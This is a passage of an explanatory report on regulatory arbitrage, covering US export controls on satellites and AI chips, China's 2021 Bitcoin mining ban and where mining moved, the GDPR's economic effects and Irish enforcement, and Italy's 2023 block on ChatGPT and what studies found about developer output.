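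More than a decade after the change, Europe's main substitute therefore depended on American parts. Substitutes for individual components were easier to make. Hoffner reports that 257 organisations in the 2014 survey said foreign customers were designing American products out of their systems or avoiding them. Another 128 said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors for products including antennas and atomic clocks. One said European manufacturers had asked local suppliers to copy its designs, and that those suppliers then sold the copies in the United States as well.

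A hypothetical example shows why foreign buyers pay to replace American parts. Suppose a European manufacturer builds ten satellites a year and could replace the American parts for an extra $3 million per satellite. It would not normally spend the extra $30 million a year, but doing so is worthwhile if the American parts prevent it from taking one Chinese order a year that would bring in a profit of $40 million. The extra cost will probably fall as the new supplier gains experience, so the manufacturer may keep using the European parts even after the control ends. Uncertainty about future approvals can be enough to cause this, even if the United States never refuses a licence.

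Governments may fund substitutes that no company would fund. American firms told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the European Space Agency had directed European companies to find suppliers outside the United States, and the European agency also funded competing products. But some of these substitutes would have appeared without the export controls, because Europe had other reasons to want its own space industry, including jobs and military independence. In the same years, it was developing Galileo, its alternative to the American GPS.

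The United States partly reversed the satellite rule in 2014. After the Departments of Defense and State studied the risks at Congress's request in *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), Congress allowed the president to move many satellites back to the Commerce Department's list. The Office of Space Commerce's *Export Controls* dates the change for commercial communications satellites to 10 November 2014. But *Space Export Controls Update* (2014) notes that Congress still prohibited exports of these satellites and related items to China. The reform removed delays for friendly customers, but buyers in China, which had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites, still had the same reason to buy from other countries.

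### How quickly a substitute appears

The two cases suggest that how hard a product is to copy largely determines how long an export control on it works. Strong encryption methods were public knowledge, and a small team could turn them into a product. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, programmers in at least three countries were soon maintaining their own versions. A satellite needs thousands of specialised parts, and European manufacturers could replace some of them much sooner than others.

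The chips that train and run AI models are harder still to copy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, responded much as Netscape had, by designing weaker versions for export. The government then restricted those too. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for one of them, the H20, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. That October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

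Nvidia's loss was large but affordable. China had provided $17 billion, or about 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. Customers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than the industry could make, so Nvidia could use much of the same factory capacity to serve them. As with Elwell's programmers, the cost to the American economy was therefore probably much smaller than the lost sales. The more lasting risk for Nvidia is that Chinese customers will get used to Chinese chips and the software written for them.

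Chinese firms had not filled the gap in AI chips by 2025. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. His department had an interest in showing that its policy worked, but Chinese factories were in fact unable to buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Netherlands and Japan had also tightened their own limits on chipmaking equipment in 2023, under American pressure. European satellite makers had been free to replace American suppliers in China, but the main alternative suppliers of chipmaking equipment joined the controls. These figures show that a substitute for AI chips takes longer to develop than one for encryption, but Chinese production has probably grown since 2025, so they don't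 show how long the American lead will last.

China's response also suggests that a government cannot easily win back customers by relaxing a control. After the United States agreed in the summer of 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022, and each new American restriction gave Chinese companies another reason to use domestic chips. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds, but by then China had its own reasons to limit purchases.

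## China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining computers are much easier to move than chip factories. In May and June 2021 China, then the largest host of Bitcoin mining, ordered the industry to stop. By the end of the year miners had replaced nearly all the lost computing power, much of it in the United States and some secretly in China.

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank or company in charge of it. Miners are the people and firms whose computers add each new batch of transactions to its public record. The computers compete by guessing numbers until one finds a number that passes a test set by the software. Only the winner receives new bitcoins and transaction fees. The software adjusts the difficulty so that someone wins about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. A miner needs little more than specialised machines, cheap electricity and an internet connection.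 De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues estimated in *Revisiting Bitcoin’s carbon footprint* (2022) that 2.9 million machines were competing in May 2021, using about 13 gigawatts of power.

The network's hash rate is the total number of guesses that miners make per second. Anyone can estimate it, because the difficulty of the test and the time of each win are public. Daily estimates vary with luck, but a large fall is unmistakable. Few industries have a continuous measure of worldwide activity that doesn't depend on firms' own reports.

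### The shutdown and the recovery

China had banned cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017, but not mining. In February 2021 Inner Mongolia, a coal-rich region, drafted a ban on new mining projects. The national crackdown began on 21 May, when a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised action against Bitcoin mining and trading. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) lists the orders that followed in the four provinces with about 90% of Chinese mining: Inner Mongolia on 25 May, Xinjiang on 9 June, Yunnan on 12 June and Sichuan on 18 June. Sichuan told electricity companies to cut miners off immediately.

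In September eleven national agencies issued a joint notice on mining. It prohibited new projects, ordered existing ones to close, and barred power companies and lenders from serving them, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). In *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the official news agency Xinhua gave the aims as saving energy and cutting carbon emissions, and added that mining "contributes little to the economy". The People's Bank of China gave separate reasons for acting against trading, including fraud and money laundering, in its *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*.

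The hash rate fell to a low of 57 quintillion guesses per second on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). That figure is an estimate for a single day. De Vries and colleagues put the fall between May and early July at 45%. By 21 December the hash rate had recovered to 194 quintillion, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248 quintillion.

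Global mining recovered quickly because the network pays out the same number of new bitcoins however much computing power takes part. Suppose a miner in Texas has 1% of the world's hash rate and 45% of the network shuts down. The miner's share rises to about 1.8% (1 divided by 55), so once the software has adjusted the difficulty, the same machines earn about 80% more bitcoins from the same electricity. This gives miners a strong reason to plug in more machines, and Chinese miners had plenty of idle ones. Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) reason in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that miners will keep adding machines until profits return to normal. If they are right, a national ban doesn't reduce the world's mining in the long run unless it also lowers the price of Bitcoin.

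### Where the mining went

The table gives the Cambridge centre's estimates of where mining took place. The April figure for China comes from *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025), which reproduces the centre's data.

| Share of world hash rate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 44.0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
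| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban. It had been 75.5% in September 2019, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). The American hash rate also grew by about two-thirds between January and June 2021, so the United States would probably have gained some share even without the ban.

These estimates rely on data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. A pool can see each member's internet address, which usually reveals the member's country. Four pools, with about 44% of the world's mining in October 2021, shared such data with the Cambridge centre. But miners can hide their location by routing traffic through another country. Germany and Ireland together appeared to have 5% of the world's mining in January 2022, although the centre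 knew of no significant operations in either.

China's reported share of zero in August is almost certainly wrong. It jumped to 22% in September, and nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The centre thinks many Chinese miners had kept working behind foreign IP addresses, then switched to local ones as they grew more confident. They had a reason to switch, because a distant connection slows a miner down and reduces its earnings. If the centre is right, the August shares of the other countries are too high.

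Miners can't disguise the world total in this way, so sudden shutdowns can be used to check the location data. The world hash rate fell by 45% in mid-2021, close to China's 44% share. It fell by 15% when Kazakhstan's internet went down in January 2022, and that country's estimated share was 13% to 18%. Most Chinese machines therefore probably stopped in June, and many must have restarted secretly over the summer.

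Customs records provide separate evidence of the move. George and colleagues found that after the ban, Chinese exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose by 30% relative to exports of similar electronics, mostly because of sales to the United States. American imports of the machines rose by 58% relative to similar products, and they went mainly to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia. Imports from countries other than China also rose, which suggests that American miners were buying new machines as well as taking in idle Chinese ones. The world's leading maker of the machines, Bitmain, was based in Beijing, so China kept the manufacturing even though it lost much of its mining.

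### Strain on the receiving power grids

Kazakhstan was nearby and had cheap coal power. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of machines crossing the border, and the head of a Kazakh hosting company taking dozens of calls a day from China. The country's electricity use rose by 7.4% in the first nine months after the ban, according to Ibañez and colleagues, and the grid suffered repeated power cuts. The government then raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered mines. In 2023, about two years after the ban, a new law required miners to hold licences and limited them to surplus power from the national grid.

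Texas had a larger grid, but other customers there still paid for the growth of mining. Lee, Wu and Dessler (2023) estimated in *A quantification of how much crypto-miners are driving up the wholesale cost* that each gigawatt of mining raised wholesale electricity prices by 2%. About one gigawatt was running at the time, and miners had applied to connect another 27. If they had built it all and the effect had stayed proportional, prices would have risen by more than half, but developers often apply for far more power than they use. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring new users of 75 megawatts or more, including mines and data centres, to be able to cut their demand in an emergency.

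Other governments' policies on mining varied. Quebec capped the power available to miners in 2019. Kentucky approved tax breaks for them in March 2021, two months before the Chinese crackdown. In November 2022, New York stopped issuing new permits for two years to fossil-fuel plants that power mines on site. Russia legalised mining in 2024, then banned it from January 2025 in ten regions, several of them short of electricity.

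None of these governments had agreed to join China's ban, so they broke no agreement by hosting miners. Kentucky competed for the industry, as a race to the bottom would predict, but several other hosts tightened their rules once mines arrived. Mining causes power cuts and higher prices where the machines run, so a government can have good reason to limit it whatever its neighbours do.

### Emissions after the move

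The ban's effect on the climate depended on where miners moved their machines. De Vries and colleagues estimated that renewable sources supplied 41.6% of the Bitcoin network's electricity in 2020 but only 25.1% in August 2021. Miners had lost access to cheap hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan, where many used to move for the rainy season, and some now relied on Kazakhstan's inefficient coal plants. Emissions per unit of electricity rose by 17%.

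That estimate uses each grid's average emissions, which can mislead. A mine that opens near a dam may take hydropower that other customers would have used, so a coal plant runs harder to supply them. George and colleagues looked at which power plants changed their output. After the ban, fossil-fuel generation fell even in Yunnan, where more than 80% of electricity is renewable. In the American mining states, older coal plants ran an extra 1.8 hours a day. Chinese mining was therefore probably never as clean as its location suggested.

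George and colleagues conclude that the ban reduced emissions worldwide, but that relocation cancelled about a third of the benefit. They compared mining provinces with other Chinese provinces, and mining states with other American states, which avoids counting a relocated mine twice. Monthly electricity use fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in each of four Chinese provinces and rose by 419 GWh in each of five American states. The total American increase of 2,095 GWh offset 31% of the total Chinese reduction of 6,768 GWh. For fossil-fuel generation, the share was 37%. The result depends somewhat on the method, since their separate estimates for the two countries, a fall of 4,679 GWh in China and a rise of 2,078 GWh in the United States, imply that 44% of the saving was offset.

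The true leakage was probably higher. The calculation covers only China and the United States, leaving out Kazakhstan and all other countries, although a rougher comparison found no clear rise in electricity use in the other mining countries as a group. The data also stop in July 2023. Bitcoin's price fell by about three-quarters between November 2021 and November 2022, which made mining less profitable everywhere and would have held back its growth in America. The recovery of the hash rate doesn't show that electricity use recovered too, because newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity.

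Ibañez and colleagues simulated bans in other places, assuming displaced mining would spread across the remaining countries in proportion to their existing shares. A ban in coal-dependent Kazakhstan would cut the network's emissions by 7.6%, while one in Canada would raise them by 5.6%. Within China, a ban in Xinjiang would lower annual emissions by 3.1 million tonnes, while one in Sichuan would raise them by 1.7 million. These figures also rely on average emissions for most mines, so they may overstate the increases from bans in places with clean grids.

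### What the ban cost China and what it achieved

Mining was a small part of the Chinese economy. Miners worldwide earned about 900 new bitcoins a day in 2021, worth about $15 billion over the year. By a rough calculation, a 44% share would have been just under $7 billion, or about 0.04% of China's national income. The actual loss was smaller, since about half of a miner's costs are for energy, which other customers could use instead. The four mining provinces sold 14% more electricity to other provinces after the ban, although new dams supplied part of the increase.

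The ban may even have helped some local economies. SSTI, an American organisation that promotes regional innovation, summarises research that links the arrival of mining to an 8.2% drop in local GDP and attributes it to miners crowding out other industrial users of electricity. Part of that drop could instead reflect where miners choose to go, since places with weak industry often have cheap spare power. But it is hard to find evidence that the ban did much harm to China's productivity.

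China got some of the energy savings it wanted. Its electricity use fell by 4,679 GWh a month, or 0.59%, and emissions fell by nearly 4 million tonnes a month, or 0.35%. De Vries and colleagues' figure of 13 gigawatts for the whole network implies that Chinese Bitcoin mining had used about 4,200 GWh a month. The measured saving looks too high, because it is about what a complete stop would have produced and much mining continued in secret. The mining of other currencies may explain the difference. In Sichuan, where small dams can power hidden mines, electricity use did not fall.

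The mining ban could do much less for financial stability. New bitcoins appear at the same rate wherever miners work, so only the separate restrictions on trading could keep Chinese savers from buying them.

Enforcement has also weakened. China had 14% of global Bitcoin mining in October 2025, the third-largest share in the world, according to *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a Reuters article carried by LexisNexis. The article attributed the return to cheap electricity and a data centre boom in some provinces. The United States had about 38% and Russia 16%, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*, which also reports that Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. In the second quarter of 2026, the top three countries still had about 66%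 of the world's hash rate, according to *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026).

Mining worldwide now uses more electricity than ever but seems to get it from cleaner sources. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* reports preliminary Cambridge estimates that annual use rose from 138 terawatt-hours in June 2024 to 190 in December 2025, while emissions rose from 40 to 48 million tonnes. Coal's share of the electricity had already fallen from 36.6% in 2022 to 8.9% in a survey the University of Cambridge published in 2025. But these later figures come from companies that volunteered answers, so they probably leave out illegal mines in Xinjiang.

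### Why mining moves so easily

A few technicians can look after thousands of Bitcoin mining machines almost anywhere, whereas Biogen had to be near Harvard or MIT because the scientists it needed were there. Miners often keep their machines in shipping containers, sometimes next to a gas well with no connection to the grid, and they can switch off when power is expensive. AI servers need better cooling, faster networks and steadier power, which limits where companies can build data centres for them.

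Bitcoin mining machines are easy to ship and sell. A machine that worked in Sichuan works just as well in Texas, so a miner who doesn't want to emigrate can sell it to someone there. Ibañez and colleagues estimate that a machine lasts two to five years, so even an owner who can't move the old machines can soon send their replacements to a different country.

Miners also have no local customers to lose by moving, because the Bitcoin network pays the winning miner regardless of location. Governments therefore lack the leverage that market-access rules normally give them.

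Finally, buyers treat every bitcoin as the same, wherever it was mined. Customers might pay more for a better car or a safer drug from a strictly regulated country, but almost nobody pays extra for a bitcoin mined on a clean grid. Miners therefore compete almost entirely on cost. Energy is about half of that cost, so even a small difference in electricity prices can make them move.

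## Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to firms that serve Europeans, wherever those firms are. A firm can't escape it by moving abroad and keeping its European customers, whereas Bitcoin miners could leave China without losing any customers. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes it as an extension of a 1995 directive, so few of its duties were entirely new, but the penalties were much higher.

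Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, including their computer's internet address. A firm needs a legal basis to use it, such as the person's consent. It must state its purpose in advance and collect only the data necessary for that purpose. People can ask to see, correct or delete what a firm holds on them. Firms also have to keep records, protect the data, report breaches and in many cases appoint a data protection officer. Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, point out that the law prohibits almost no use of data outright. But its conditions can amount to a ban, for instance when a firm can't contact the people whose consent it needs.

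The law covers every firm established in the EU, wherever its customers live, and every firm elsewhere that offers goods or services to people in the EU. A Paris firm that moved to Texas would therefore escape the law for its American customers but not for its French ones. Similarly, Facebook announced in April 2018 that it would move the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe and North America from its Irish company to its American one. A few firms gave up European customers altogether, including the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, which blocked European readers when enforcement began.

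Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. For a company that earns a tenth of its revenue in Europe, a fine of 4% of worldwide revenue equals 40% of its European revenue. Even a company that does most of its business elsewhere therefore has good reason to comply.

### What compliance costs

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a cloud-computing company to compare EU firms with similar American ones, excluding multinationals. Two years after enforcement began, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison predicted. In the paper's model, this response corresponds to a 22% rise in the cost of data.

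| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Total costs rose so little because data accounts for only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing, and that spending is a small part of most firms' costs. Across EU firms in these industries, the increase was €18.1 billion a year. If a software firm's costs rise by 0.6% for the same output, its total factor productivity falls by about 0.6%. That is much less than the 2.6% fall that American clean air rules caused among heavy polluters, although the 0.6% figure leaves out any effect on innovation.

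Martin and von Grafenstein reassessed the evidence in February 2026 and reject the 22% estimate. Europe's demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, and the gap apparently arose because American use grew even faster. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated, which could explain much of the difference. The gap was also widest among manufacturers, who probably use less personal data than software firms. In the model, the cost of data is calculated from how much firms store relative to how much they compute, but the GDPR restricts computing with personal data too. These objections are serious, but they don't show that the true cost is lower. Martin and von Grafenstein think legal uncertainty and apparent prohibitions deter firms more than a higher price for data does.

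*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) examines the accounts of 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries outside the EU. It compares industries that sold a lot to EU households with industries that sold less. After 2018, profits fell by 2.1% at the technology firms most exposed to European customers, but sales did not change, so the loss seems to have come from compliance costs rather than lost customers. The effect across all firms was not significant, and the effect on technology firms was no longer detectable from 2019.

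Frey and Presidente don't necessarily regard the relationship as causal, and their data contain few small firms. Their estimate also changed a great deal before publication. The working paper behind Citi's *Financial Consequences of the GDPR* had estimated that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2%.

### Missing apps and missing investors

The largest estimate of lost innovation comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps leaving the store rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018. The number available fell by about a third that year, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

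The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage, so users lost little when they disappeared. The missing new apps probably mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not predict which apps would succeed, since otherwise they would have dropped only the weakest ideas. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the lower rate of entry would reduce the value that consumers get from apps by 32%.

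But Google was clearing out old and poor-quality apps at the same time. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, note that the number of apps began to fall almost two months before GDPR enforcement began. Apple's store, which had no such purge, lost only about a tenth of its apps afterwards, a similar share to before. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes but thought they came too early or too late to explain the departures.

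Janßen and colleagues' comparison between countries doesn't settle the dispute. Within a year, 42% of apps made in the EU left, compared with 38% to 50% of those made in six other countries, including India and Japan. They interpret this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but it is also what one would expect if Google had caused the departures.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because the number of new apps on Apple's store also fell by about half. But the decline on both stores started before enforcement, and without an unaffected group for comparison, nobody can tell how much of it the law caused. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These answers suggest the law had an effect, although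 the survey left out developers who had already quit.

Venture capital investment also fell. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises research by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman on deals from January 2014 to April 2019. After enforcement began, the monthly number of deals for European ventures fell by 26% relative to American ones, and by 31% for ventures that relied more on data. A deal that moved from Europe to the United States would count twice in this comparison, as a European loss and an American gain, but a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

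Much of the change came from American investors. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that European deals led by Americans fell by 21% in number and 13% in value. Deals by European investors fell by 13% and 4.5%, but these falls were not statistically significant. Americans also joined more deals that Europeans led, perhaps because the local partner understood the law better. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) puts the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and finds that the decline eased over time.

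This is the best evidence that the GDPR moved activity abroad. Foreign competitors have to follow the same rules to serve European customers, but investors can avoid those rules by funding companies that serve Americans. European venture investment kept growing until 2021, so the law seems only to have slowed its growth.

### Business that shifted to large firms

Some firms gained from other firms' losses. Most websites use outside companies, known as vendors, to place advertisements and analyse their visitors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied more than 27,000 leading websites and found that their use of vendors fell by 15% in the week after enforcement began. An earlier draft, *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), reports that websites were more likely to drop small vendors, which made the market 17% more concentrated. Use of vendors had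 largely recovered by the end of the year.

In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that the market became more concentrated. Most vendors lost share while Google gained. A lawyer or a new records system costs a large company much less per customer than it costs a small one. Large companies also deal directly with more people, whom they can ask for consent. Because some of the business that small firms lose goes to larger ones, adding up small firms' losses would overstate the loss to the economy. But if new firms are the main source of new ideas, as Martin and von Grafenstein argue, the shift could still slow innovation.

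The law also created a market for compliance software. Several of the new companies reached valuations above $1 billion, but American firms came to dominate the market. They had more capital, and the Brussels effect gave them customers at home, because American companies that served Europeans needed the software too.

### Losses that may be privacy

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites. Weekly visits were 4.9% below the expected level after three months and 10% below it after 18 months. The smallest sites lost the most, while nearly a quarter of all sites gained visits.

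Recorded visits to a website may fall even when actual visits don't. Goldberg, in *Balancing Act*, explains that if websites only record less, the law is protecting privacy, whereas a fall in real activity is an economic loss. Suppose a shop's website has 100 visitors and 10 of them refuse tracking. Its statistics show 90 visitors, but it may sell as much as before. Martin and von Grafenstein cite estimates that 5% to 15% of people refuse, and studies find that visits and online revenue fell by similar percentages. Some revenue was probably lost, because advertising works less well with less data, but the missing records make the loss look larger.

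The 26% fall in stored data is similarly ambiguous. A firm loses nothing by deleting old customer records it never used, which is what the EU wanted, but a hospital that deletes records it needed for research loses something valuable.

The measured gains in privacy are modest. On European news sites, the average number of cookies from outside companies fell from about 87 to 32 when enforcement began, then rose again to 58. (Cookies are small files that can track people from site to site.) *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) concludes that the tracking industry's structure is largely unchanged. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, but it had already been declining.

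Researchers have also studied the law's benefits less than its costs. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, finds that most studies of the law's wider effects measure economic consequences rather than whether it achieves its aims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a political explanation for the attention to costs. Firms lobby against these costs because they appear in company accounts, while the value of privacy is not recorded in any accounts.

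### How much innovation Europe lost

Martin and von Grafenstein expected the GDPR to have had at most a modest effect on innovation. After reviewing the research, they concluded that the harm was significant, even though they rejected the studies of apps and cloud computing.

A study of German firms found that total innovation did not fall up to 2020, but the type of innovation changed. Sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Firms may have been redesigning existing products to comply instead of inventing new ones. The effect is small but could accumulate if it continued.

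Surveys suggest a larger problem. Every year from 2020 to 2024, Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, surveyed companies, and each time at least 56% of respondents said the GDPR had stopped or prevented an innovation project in the previous 12 months. The answers don't show how valuable the projects were, and companies have a reason to exaggerate the burden of a rule they dislike. In a 2019 survey by the research institute ZEW, 35% of firms said the law made innovation harder, fewer than 5% said it helped, and 40% saw no effect.

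Medical research may have suffered most, because health data get extra protection and public hospitals are cautious. Members of a Scandinavian research group said they had spent more time on compliance than on research. However, a Finnish study found that the GDPR had not reduced research using medical registries, but that a later national law had.

Some evidence suggests that the GDPR had benefits. Among 11 large American financial companies, those with more European business later invested more in AI and earned more from it. The GDPR had forced them to organise their data, which is also useful for AI. This resembles the Porter hypothesis, but the sample is tiny and the companies could still use their American data under looser rules. Another study found that the GDPR had no short-term effect on connections between internet networks.

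Other recent assessments are also divided. *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025), by Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, concludes that the law harmed EU trade and productivity, although rules on data can help trade by increasing trust. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Bradford considers it too simple to blame the GDPR for Europe's lag in innovation. The evidence suggests moderate economic harm, concentrated in small and data-heavy firms. But most of the measurements stop around 2021, so they can't show whether the harm has grown since.

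### Similar laws in other countries

Many governments strengthened their privacy laws after the GDPR. In a race to the bottom, they would have kept those laws weak to attract European business. California passed a privacy law in June 2018. Brazil passed a law similar to the GDPR that August, and China did so in 2021, although its law leaves the Chinese state wide access to data. Demirer and colleagues cite a count of 157 countries with data privacy laws by early 2022. That count can't measure the GDPR's influence, because it includes EU members and laws older than the GDPR, and some of the laws may exist mainly on paper. But it is hard to reconcile with many governments using weak privacy laws to attract business.

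Governments had two good reasons to adopt such laws. A privacy law mostly protects a country's own people, so it can be worth having whatever other countries do. It can also improve access to European data. The GDPR lets firms send personal data freely to countries whose protection the European Commission judges adequate, while transfers to other countries need special contracts or other safeguards. The Commission approved Japan in 2019 and South Korea in 2021, after both had strengthened their protections. The prospect of easier transfers makes staying out less attractive, as the trade penalty does in the game.

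After leaving the EU in 2020, Britain had an unusually good opportunity to offer technology companies a much lighter law, but it kept the GDPR almost unchanged. A 2025 act loosened some rules, though not enough for the EU to withdraw its approval of data transfers to Britain. Pressure to loosen the GDPR now also comes from within the EU, where the Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025.

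### The dispute over Irish enforcement

Companies found more room for arbitrage inside the EU. The GDPR is the same in every member state, but a company operating across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main European base. (A company without one answers to every national regulator, which is how Italy's could act against ChatGPT in 2023.) Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland. Most of them settled there before the GDPR, partly for the low taxes, but the law made this small country's Data Protection Commission responsible for much of the industry.

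Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies captured the Irish regulator to prevent enforcement, but their short account gives no evidence. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Helen Dixon, who led the regulator at the time, rejected such criticism, arguing that inquiries into global companies are complex and that the regulator must follow fair procedures for its decisions to survive in court. The regulator later said it had imposed two-thirds of the value of all GDPR fines in Europe in 2022.

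The Irish commission's early fines partly support the critics. It fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, but it had proposed no more than €50 million until other countries' regulators objected and their joint board told it to raise the fine. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine up to then, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It had proposed to stop the transfers without a fine, and the board again overruled it. The board therefore limited what a company could gain from having a lenient regulator, although it could do little about delays before the Irish commission produced a draft decision.

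More recently the commission has imposed large fines without being overruled. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 and TikTok €530 million in May 2025, and no other regulator objected to either decision. Meta and TikTok appealed against their fines, and Ireland can't collect a fine until its courts have confirmed it.

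## Two sudden cut-offs of AI models: Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026

In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to block ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. In June 2026 the US government used export law to bar foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Neither cut-off lasted more than about four weeks. Economists used the Italian block to measure what programmers lose when a tool is suddenly withdrawn. The American order led a member of the Austrian government to propose that Europe try to attract Anthropic.

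### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The Italian authority announced its order on Friday 31 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a huge scale to train its models. Italians regained access on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to these concerns.

Determined users could regain access sooner through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a person's internet traffic through another country, so a programmer in Milan could appear to be in Paris. Programmers also still had GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool built with OpenAI's technology. Studies of the block therefore measure the loss of easy access to one popular tool, which is much milder than a ban on AI.

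### How a 50% loss disappeared

The best-known estimate of the damage uses timestamped records of activity in public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France before and after the block. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered.

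The 50% refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On a normal day, about 2.4% of users published one. The block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points among the nearly 1,000 Italians in the data who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. By a rough calculation, they would normally have published releases on about 46 occasions over the two days, and about 23 of those were missing. With so few releases, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to about 90%.

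Kreitmeir and Raschky also tested three broader measures of activity and found no significant change in any. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any of the four measures. One of the eight tests therefore gave a clear result. If the tests were independent and the block had no effect, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in three.

They suggested that programmers had lost the time looking for ways round the block. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale, relative to the level predicted from searches in other EU countries. Italian use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a free network that hides where a person is, also rose by about 9% over the week. These data show that people tried to get round the block, but not whether the people who set up a VPN were the ones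 who published fewer releases.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their study in 2024 with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which used a much larger sample and a broader measure of output.

| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure, per user per day | Whether the user published a release | Whether the user did any productive work |
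| Period after the block | Two working days, then three more | Four working days |
| Main split | With or without an organisation | Account opened before 2017, or later |
| Main result | Releases down about 50% for two days in one group | No overall change; newer users did more |

The block had no significant effect on whether users overall did productive work. Among less experienced users (those with newer accounts), the share active on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%, a gain of about 8% that is only weakly significant. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed, which suggests that the quality of their work improved. This increase in accepted changes remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

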